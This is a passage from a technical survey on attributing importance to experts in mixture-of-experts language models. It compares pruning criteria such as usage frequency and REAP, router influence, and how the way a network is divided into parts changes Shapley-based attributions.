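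The value of d can also be small when two experts differ greatly in average importance. Suppose removing one expert raises the loss by 0.02 on average and removing another raises it by 0.01. The first matters twice as much on average, but if the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tokens, d is only 0.1.

More fundamentally, the test measures only the second factor in the identity, the effect per use, because both experts in each comparison run on the same token. Even if frequently selected experts matter no more than others each time they run, they would still tend to have larger total effects because they run more often. The audit is therefore evidence against the idea that a router selects some experts often because they do more important work. To find out whether usage predicts total effects, a researcher would have to remove each expert from every token and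 measure the loss over the whole text.

The audit also measured the loss only at the token where it removed the expert, so it would measure no influence from module D in the four-module example and would miss most of what super experts do. It did not test shared experts.

### Does redundancy make the choice of experts irrelevant?

Engmann and colleagues suggest that deleting low-ranked experts works because the models are so redundant that almost any choice is harmless. Their evidence is the OLMoE experiment mentioned earlier, in which they removed up to seven of a layer's eight active experts, starting with the highest gate weight. In layers 0, 1, 7, 8 and 9, removing seven raised the average loss by no more than 0.083, a 9% rise in perplexity. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. The median rise there was below 0.02, but for one token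 in twenty the loss rose by at least 2.6.

That experiment altered one layer at one token. Permanently deleting an expert affects every token, and engineers usually delete experts from all the layers, so small errors can build up. If redundancy made the choice of experts irrelevant, choosing at random would work as well as any other method. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three models in the audit. The intact model averaged 28.5% on two mathematics tests. Deleting a quarter of the experts in each layer reduced the average to 24.9% when the most-used experts were kept and to 7.4% when the choice was random. Usage frequency therefore helped identify which experts mattered to the model's performance, even though it had failed the audit's token-by-token test.

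### Scoring experts by what they add

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, designed a score that deliberately leaves usage frequency out. They start from what happens after a deletion. If the router would have selected the deleted expert j, it now runs the next-best expert i in its place, with a gate weight no larger than gⱼ. The main error is the difference between the two experts' weighted outputs, and its length is at most

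gⱼ(x) · (‖Eⱼ(x)‖ + ‖Eᵢ(x)‖),

where ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ is the length of expert j's output vector. The substitute varies from token to token, so Lasby and colleagues use only the part that depends on the deleted expert:

REAP score of expert j = average of gⱼ(x) · ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens that select expert j.

REAP scores each expert by the average length of the vector it adds, then deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. The average covers only the tokens that select the expert, because an average over all tokens would also depend on how often the expert is used. Suppose one expert runs on 1,000 tokens and adds a vector of length 1 each time, while another runs on 10 tokens and adds vectors of length 20. Their total lengths are 1,000 and 200, so a score based on totals would delete the second expert first. Their REAP scores are 1 and 20, so REAP would delete the first expert first.

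Ranking experts by their totals suits an engineer who wants the smallest total error on the sample text, because an error that happens more often adds more to that total. REAP's order is safer when the sample contains too few of the inputs that the rarely used expert handles.

Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with usage frequency and with EAN, a score that uses the size of an expert's output but not its gate weight. The table shows the fraction of correct answers after they deleted half the experts in every layer, without further training.

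| | Intact | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, coding | 0.636 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.619 |
| Kimi-K2, coding | 0.631 | 0.056 | 0.487 | 0.624 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, coding | 0.580 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 0.882 | 0.613 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 0.887 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.857 |

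Pruning by frequency removed almost all of the two largest models' ability to write code, while REAP preserved almost all of it. EAN's results on those models were much closer to REAP's than to frequency's, so most of the improvement came from considering the size of the outputs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B's mathematics tests, however, frequency did as well as EAN and REAP.

Despite its success, REAP doesn't measure influence, because it only observes the intact model, and a large output can point in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. In Qwen1.5-MoE, Engmann and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 between an expert's gate weight and how far removing the expert shifted the residual stream. But the correlation between that shift and a measure of how much of it reached the output scores was at most 0.39.

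REAP scores also depend on the sample text. When Lasby and colleagues calculated them on web text from C4 instead of programming examples, the compressed models' coding accuracy collapsed. Some models no longer produced coherent text and scored 0%. On multiple-choice questions, C4 worked slightly better than the programming examples. Averaging over active tokens can protect an expert that is rarely active on the sample, but not one whose inputs are missing from it.

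### When frequency is a good guide

Several studies from 2026 found that usage frequency works well in some settings. Before training their second copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, Li and Liu tried different ways to choose which half of the experts to replace. The final model scored 42.63% when they chose by frequency, 43.01% with REAP and 40.39% with output size alone. Training on the same data without replacing any experts gave 37.85%. The later training could repair some bad choices, which may explain why the scores for frequency and REAP were so close. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing well, because there was no random choice for comparison.

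Frequency of use can also be an excellent guide without further training, up to a point. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) deleted experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested the pruned model on programming problems. The intact model scores 60.6% on these problems.

| Experts kept in each layer, of 128 | 96 | 64 | 48 |
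|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Most-used | 61.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest REAP score | 59.8 | 52.5 | 38.4 |

Removing the least-used quarter of the experts left the model performing as well as the intact one, while removing a random quarter left it unable to solve any problems. When half the experts were removed, frequency of use was almost useless for choosing which to keep.

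The identity at the start of this section suggests why. An expert that is never used on a set of inputs has no influence on those inputs, though it may influence others. Frequency should work well when the task is narrow enough that many experts are rarely used and the engineer deletes only those. In Li and Liu's experiment, for example, half of the experts received about a quarter of the selections on mathematical text before training, so the least-used half can't have received more than that. As the engineer deletes more experts, they have to choose among those that run regularly, and differences in effect per use matter more.

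Frequency should also work better when experts differ widely in how often they are used but little in their effect per use. Balanced training removes much of the variation in usage on mixed text. In Wang, Tao and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, frequency did well on mathematics when usage was counted on mathematics problems. With half the experts deleted, the model that kept its most-used experts scored 53.0%, compared with 57.3% for REAP and 10.9% for a random choice. When usage was counted on web text, it scored 29.4% on general knowledge and reasoning tests, far below the 48.2% from a random choice. On two of those tests, which have four answer options, it did no better than guessing.

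The choice of sample can matter more than the choice of score. Three of these studies deleted half the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested the remaining model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Study | Text used to score the experts | Intact | Frequency | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasby and colleagues | 1,024 samples of mathematics training data | 87.2 | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| Markovic-Voronov and colleagues | The model's own correct solutions | 96.4 | 66.3 | 94.7 |
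| Wang, Tao and colleagues | 32 grade-school problems | 90.0 | 27.4 | 48.0 |

Choosing experts by how often they are used lowers scores by anywhere from 1 point to 63. The sample may not explain the whole range, because the studies also ran their tests differently. But in the study that used a sample of 32 grade-school problems, the half-size model that kept the most-used experts scored 87.8% on other grade-school problems, slightly above the intact model's 86.4%. Those experts were enough for the kind of problem in the sample but not for harder ones.

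Frequency can also be part of a better method. To account for redundancy, Wang, Tao and colleagues look for a set of experts whose average outputs can together reproduce those of all the experts in the layer. On its own, this method gives rarely used and frequently used experts equal weight. Weighting each expert by its usage frequency raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score from 46.1% to 57.1% with half the experts deleted, and from 70.0% to 75.0% with a quarter deleted. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the weighting changed the average by less than one point in either case.

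Markovic-Voronov and colleagues made the opposite adjustment. Their method chooses experts to minimise the error in the layer's output, summed over all the sampled tokens. Giving more weight to tokens handled by rarely used experts improved accuracy in 16 of 22 settings. The two results are compatible. An error summed over tokens already includes usage, because frequently used experts affect more tokens, whereas a comparison of experts' average outputs leaves it out. In both cases, usage helped as one factor in the calculation, and the other factor had to come from the experts' outputs.

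The sudden failures of pruning by frequency still need an explanation. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model with 128 experts per layer, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.2% with 64 experts kept in each layer to 0.3% with 48. The cut may have removed a few essential experts, since losing many small contributions would usually cause a more gradual decline. Ali and colleagues found that one of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two super experts is in the less-used half of its layer, so deleting that half would remove it. If the same thing happens in the Qwen models, pruning by frequency while protecting the super experts should prevent much of the collapse.

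## How the verdict depends on inputs, outcome and the division into parts

Before measuring influence, a researcher has to choose inputs, an outcome and a list of parts. Each choice can determine whether a network seems to have a dominant component.

### Dominant on one task, idle on the next

*Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) gives an example from a model that controls a robot on ten benchmark tasks. One expert accounts for 67% of the router's selections on one task and almost none on the others. Another accounts for 35–45% on each of five tasks. If every task counts equally, the first expert has about 7% of the pooled selections and the second about 20%. The first expert therefore dominates one task by usage but ranks below the second overall, although the second dominates neither any task nor the total.

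A pooled share is a weighted average of the shares on separate tasks, so a component with more than half of the pooled total must have more than half on at least one task. But a component can dominate on one kind of input even when results on mixed inputs are balanced.

It's tempting to explain such differences by subject, with one expert for law and another for algebra. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that usage follows the geometry of the residual stream instead. The router multiplies a token's vector h by a matrix P to get the experts' scores, so for any two tokens

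‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Tokens with nearly equal vectors get nearly equal scores, whatever their subjects. The converse fails, because very different vectors can also get the same scores. Subject affects usage only as far as it affects the vectors, and so do style and format.

They tested this by running 60 models' solutions to 30 contest problems through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of selections. The lists for two solutions overlapped by about 60%, whether the solutions came from different models on the same problem or from the same model on different problems.

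Reading a prompt and writing an answer can also depend on different experts. In GPT-OSS-20B, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on a single paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts, but much more when the text included answers. This is another reason for caution about the Standing Committees, which were identified from the last token of each prompt. The effect may be specific to some models, since a similar test found no comparable pattern in ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't produce long reasoning.

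### Adapting a list of experts to a new task

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, asked which experts matter for one task because they needed to delete some to free memory. They were competing on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Their model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 512 routed experts in each of 48 layers and selects ten per token. It left too little free memory on the contest's hardware.

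They began with public lists of experts to keep, which another developer had made from REAP scores on coding text. They then recorded the router's selections while the model solved training puzzles. In each layer of the 288-expert list, they removed up to 16 experts that the model had hardly used on these puzzles and added the most-used experts from a longer REAP list in their place. To compare the lists, they ran each version of the model three times on 82 puzzle inputs.

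| Experts kept | Number per layer | Correct attempts, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | 78 |
| REAP list from coding text | 384 | 87 |
| REAP list from coding text | 288 | 66 |
| Most used on puzzles | 288 | 58 |
| REAP list amended by usage on puzzles | 288 | 80 |

The list based on usage alone did worst, although it retained more of the router's selections on puzzles than any other list of its length. The equally long, unamended REAP list retained about 58% of them, hardly more than a random list would. Yet swapping about 16 experts per layer in the REAP list was enough to match the intact model. Usage helped to identify experts that the task didn't need, but was a poor basis for choosing the whole list. This fits the previous section, where usage was a good guide only for small cuts.

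The comparison of usage with REAP is confounded because the two lists came from different text, and Lasby and colleagues had already found that REAP depends on its sample. The gap between 58 and 66 could also be due to chance. Nguyen and Trinh chose among the lists partly by their scores on these puzzles, which inflates the winner's score. On 90 other inputs, the amended list scored 58.4% and the 384-expert list 52.0%, but the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

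### Loss, puzzles solved and working programs

The ranking of the lists depends on which outcome is measured. Nguyen and Trinh also measured how much each list raised the loss on 49 reference solutions.

| Experts kept | Rise in loss per token | Correct attempts, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| REAP list, 384 per layer | 0.017 | 87 |
| Most used on puzzles, 288 per layer | 0.020 | 58 |
| REAP list, 288 per layer | 0.069 | 66 |

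The usage list is almost as good as the much longer REAP list when judged by loss, but it is the worst of the three when judged by puzzles solved, probably because it made the model stop reasoning too early. The average probability of the marker that ends the reasoning was 2.4 times as high as in the intact model. This increase barely affects the loss, which is averaged over tens of thousands of tokens, but the model only has to produce the marker once to stop reasoning.

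The model can also write a program that carries out the rule. With the amended list, 91 of the 248 programs it wrote didn't compile, compared with only 1 of 144 with the 384-expert list. Nguyen and Trinh then restored eight experts per layer, most of which they chose for their use on program text. In a matched test, this cut the failure rate from 37.6% to 5.5%. Those experts therefore looked essential for writing a working program, although they had looked dispensable when the outcome was a correct grid.

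### Influence on later routing

The outcome measured can also be the behavior of other components. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each component influences the choice of experts in later layers.

Their method resembles direct logit attribution but decomposes an expert's routing score instead of the answer token's score. The router computes the routing score as the dot product of the rescaled residual stream and a vector for that expert. Holding the rescaling factor fixed lets them split the score into a sum of sub-scores, one for each earlier component. They measure a component's influence on a layer as the variance of its sub-scores across that layer's experts.

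Suppose the other components give four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer selects the top two. A component that adds 5 to every score has a variance of 0 across the experts and doesn't change the selection. One that adds 4 to the last expert's score has a variance of 3 and moves that expert into the top two. Adding 4 to the first expert's score instead gives the same variance but leaves the selection unchanged. A high variance therefore shows only that a component could change the selection.

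On web text, a few experts stood out. In OLMoE they were expert 9 in layer 1, expert 30 in layer 2 and expert 14 in layer 4. As a check, Li, Zhang and colleagues set the sub-scores from each expert in layer 1 to zero, one expert at a time, and recorded how far the top eight experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 moved in the router's ranking. Zeroing expert 9's sub-scores moved them far more than zeroing those of any other expert in the layer. The rank correlation between variance and movement was between 0.58 and 0.71.

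Experts 9 and 14 depended on each other. Zeroing expert 9's output also eliminated layer 4's unusual influence, and zeroing expert 14's output left only a trace of layer 1's. This resembles the AND in the variant of the four-module example, where neither module contributes anything without the other.

These experts only partly overlap with the super experts. OLMoE has no super experts, and Mixtral's only one ranks last of the eight experts in its layer for influence on the next layer's routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, all three super experts rank in the top three of their layers. Some of the mismatch may arise because the main results leave out the first token of each text, where the role of super experts is best understood. The experiments also measure changes in routing rather than in answers. A large change in routing could leave the answer unchanged if the newly selected experts work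 equally well.

### Is the router the dominant component?

Every routed expert's contribution depends on the router, but direct logit attribution assigns the router a score of zero because it adds nothing to the residual stream. Its usage frequency is also uninformative, because it runs on every token.

The four-module example shows how much credit this could bring if no module runs without a router and the router counts as a fifth player.

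| | A | B | C | D | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, router not counted | 7 | 24 | 24 | 45 | – |
| Shapley value, router counted | 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 22.5 | 58 |

The router now dominates, with 58 points. It gets half the credit for A and for D, and two thirds of the 48 points from B and C, because the router is necessary while either B or C is enough. But any other working router would also get 58 points, so the result shows only that something has to select modules.

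*When Are Experts Misrouted?* tests the separate question of whether this router's particular choices matter by changing the choice at one token and one layer. The researchers took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and compared the router's selection with 32 alternative sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 experts with the highest scores. For each set, they measured the probability of the token that actually came next. The table gives results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternatives.

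| | Confident (above 90%) | Ambiguous (50–90%) | Fragile (50% or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best choice tested | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Router's choice was the best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

On nearly four tokens in five, the choice among these experts hardly mattered, but on fragile tokens the best set raised the probability by 20.4 points. The figure of 0.8% makes the router look worse than it is. A set picked at random from the 33 would rank first about 3% of the time and in the top ten about 30%. On fragile tokens, the router's set ranked in the top ten 36.7% of the time, so it was usually a middling choice rather than a bad one. Finding the best set also requires the next token, which the router doesn't have.

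The researchers then trained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. They sampled alternative sets of experts for difficult tokens in about 2,000 correct solutions and adjusted the router towards any set that lowered the loss. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on 90 problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics contests, with 160 attempts per problem, and measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. The retrained models did better at most values of K, but *When Are Experts Misrouted?* describes the gains as small and shows them only as curves.

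The effect was also small by more detailed measures. On the same solutions, retraining raised the proportion of fragile tokens on which the router's choice was best from 0.6% to 1.9%. Averaged over all tokens, the probability of the correct next token rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%. The experiment shows that a tiny component can affect contest results, but falls well short of showing that the last router dominates them.

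### Splitting and merging modules

An expert's output is a sum over its neurons, so anyone can describe one expert as two half-size experts that always run together. This makes the list of parts longer but doesn't change what the network computes. The table shows such splits, and one merger, applied to the four-module example.

| Division | Shapley values | Largest Shapley share | Gini of Shapley values | Largest share of removal losses |
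|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 24, 24, 45 | 45% | 0.285 | 87% |
| D split in two | 7, 24, 24, 22.5, 22.5 | 24% | 0.142 | 43% |
| A split in two | 3.5, 3.5, 24, 24, 45 | 45% | 0.414 | 87% |
| Every module split in two | 3.5, 3.5, 12, 12, 12, 12, 22.5, 22.5 | 22.5% | 0.285 | 43% |
| B and C merged | 7, 48, 45 | 48% | 0.273 | 48% |

If D is split, it no longer dominates when measured by removal, even though the network is unchanged. The Gini can fall when the largest module is split and rise when the smallest one is. If every module is split into equal halves, the Gini stays the same, the largest share halves and the effective numbers double. No part dominates if the parts are small enough, while a network treated as a single part has a 100% share.

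In these splits, each half contributes independently, so the halves' Shapley values add up to the original module's. In other splits, the total can differ. Suppose a network scores 100 when components X and Y both work and 0 otherwise.

| How X is divided | Total for X's parts | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 50 | 50 |
| Two halves, each supplying half of X's effect | 50 | 50 |
| Two halves, both necessary | 66.7 | 33.3 |
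| Two copies, either one enough | 33.3 | 66.7 |

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) uses the third case to study payments to suppliers of training data. A supplier who registers under two names can raise their total from a half to two thirds. The paper proves that no payment rule can follow the Shapley value on the registered names and always prevent suppliers from gaining this way. Under the Banzhaf index, X's total would stay at 50, but Y's score would fall to 25, so X's share would still rise to two thirds.

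One remedy is to treat all of X's parts as a single player and recalculate, as *The Shapley group value* (2014) proposes. X then gets 50 in every row. But X's value still depends on how the researcher divides everything else. If the researcher splits Y into two halves that are both necessary, X gets only 33.3.

### Neurons or whole experts?

Because the division affects the result, it needs its own justification. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue for whole experts as the unit of explanation. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from small numbers of neurons. In MoE models, a probe using one neuron often did nearly as well as one using 64, while dense models of similar active size needed more neurons. The gap was wider in models that select a smaller fraction of their experts. They reason that an expert should have a role a person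 can describe if its neurons are fairly specialised and it runs only on related tokens.

The comparison gives MoE models some advantages. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best layer and, in MoE models, the best expert in that layer, so they had many more candidates to choose from in MoE models. The probes on an expert also received only the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

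They next had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert from the texts on which its weighted output was largest. A second language model used the description to recognise other texts that activated the expert, usually with an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote prompts on which, according to the description, the expert should promote a certain word. On most of these prompts, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. On prompts written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time.

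The last two results are weaker than they sound. OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, so being among the top eight contributors may show little more than that the router selected the expert. The router leaves out the average expert on 87.5% of tokens, so 80% is no better than expected by chance. The prompts support the descriptions as predictions of when an expert runs, but they are weaker evidence that the expert determines the output, especially since the test used direct logit attribution and did not remove any experts.

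Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reach a different conclusion by scoring neurons. A neuron's score combines its activation, its expert's gate weight and the length of the vector it writes, totalled over all tokens. For each domain, such as medicine or code, they selected the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains.

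The neurons for a domain are concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also hold neurons for other domains. This concentration explains only part of the overlap, which was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if the samples shared experts but not particular neurons within them. If Zhou and colleagues had studied only whole experts, they would have missed this extra overlap. They would also have missed that the ranking of neurons kept changing between checkpoints even when the ranking of experts looked stable.

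The four-module example suggests how to choose the parts. When B and C are separate, corrupting, restoring and the Shapley value give three different sets of scores. When B and C are merged, all three give 7%, 48% and 45%, because the only interaction is now inside one part. D has 45% and doesn't dominate, so its 87% share of the removal losses came from counting two backups, B and C, as separate parts. Treating the whole network as one part would also make the measures agree, so the useful division is the finest one for which they agree. Real networks probably can't be divided into parts that don't interact, but some divisions come closer than others. In Mixtral, for instance, Lu and colleagues found that a pair of experts was a better unit than either expert alone.

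### What a testable claim has to state

The claim "Expert 69 dominates Qwen3" is too vague to test, because almost any result could fit some reading of it. To make it testable, a researcher has to specify the model, the inputs, the token positions, and whether the text is a prompt or the model's own answer. The researcher also has to specify the outcome, the measure, the replacement value, the cutoff, and the complete list of parts that share the total, including whether shared experts and the router are on it. The researcher should make these choices before seeing the scores, since changing the division into parts or the outcome can often reverse an unwelcome result.

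The finding by Lu and colleagues can be stated in a way that meets this standard. The claim would be that, on their type of factual prompt, restoring expert 69's contribution at the last position recovers, on average, more than half of the margin recovered by restoring layer 44's whole output. Their estimate was too close to one half to show whether this claim is true, but testing a larger set of facts could settle it.
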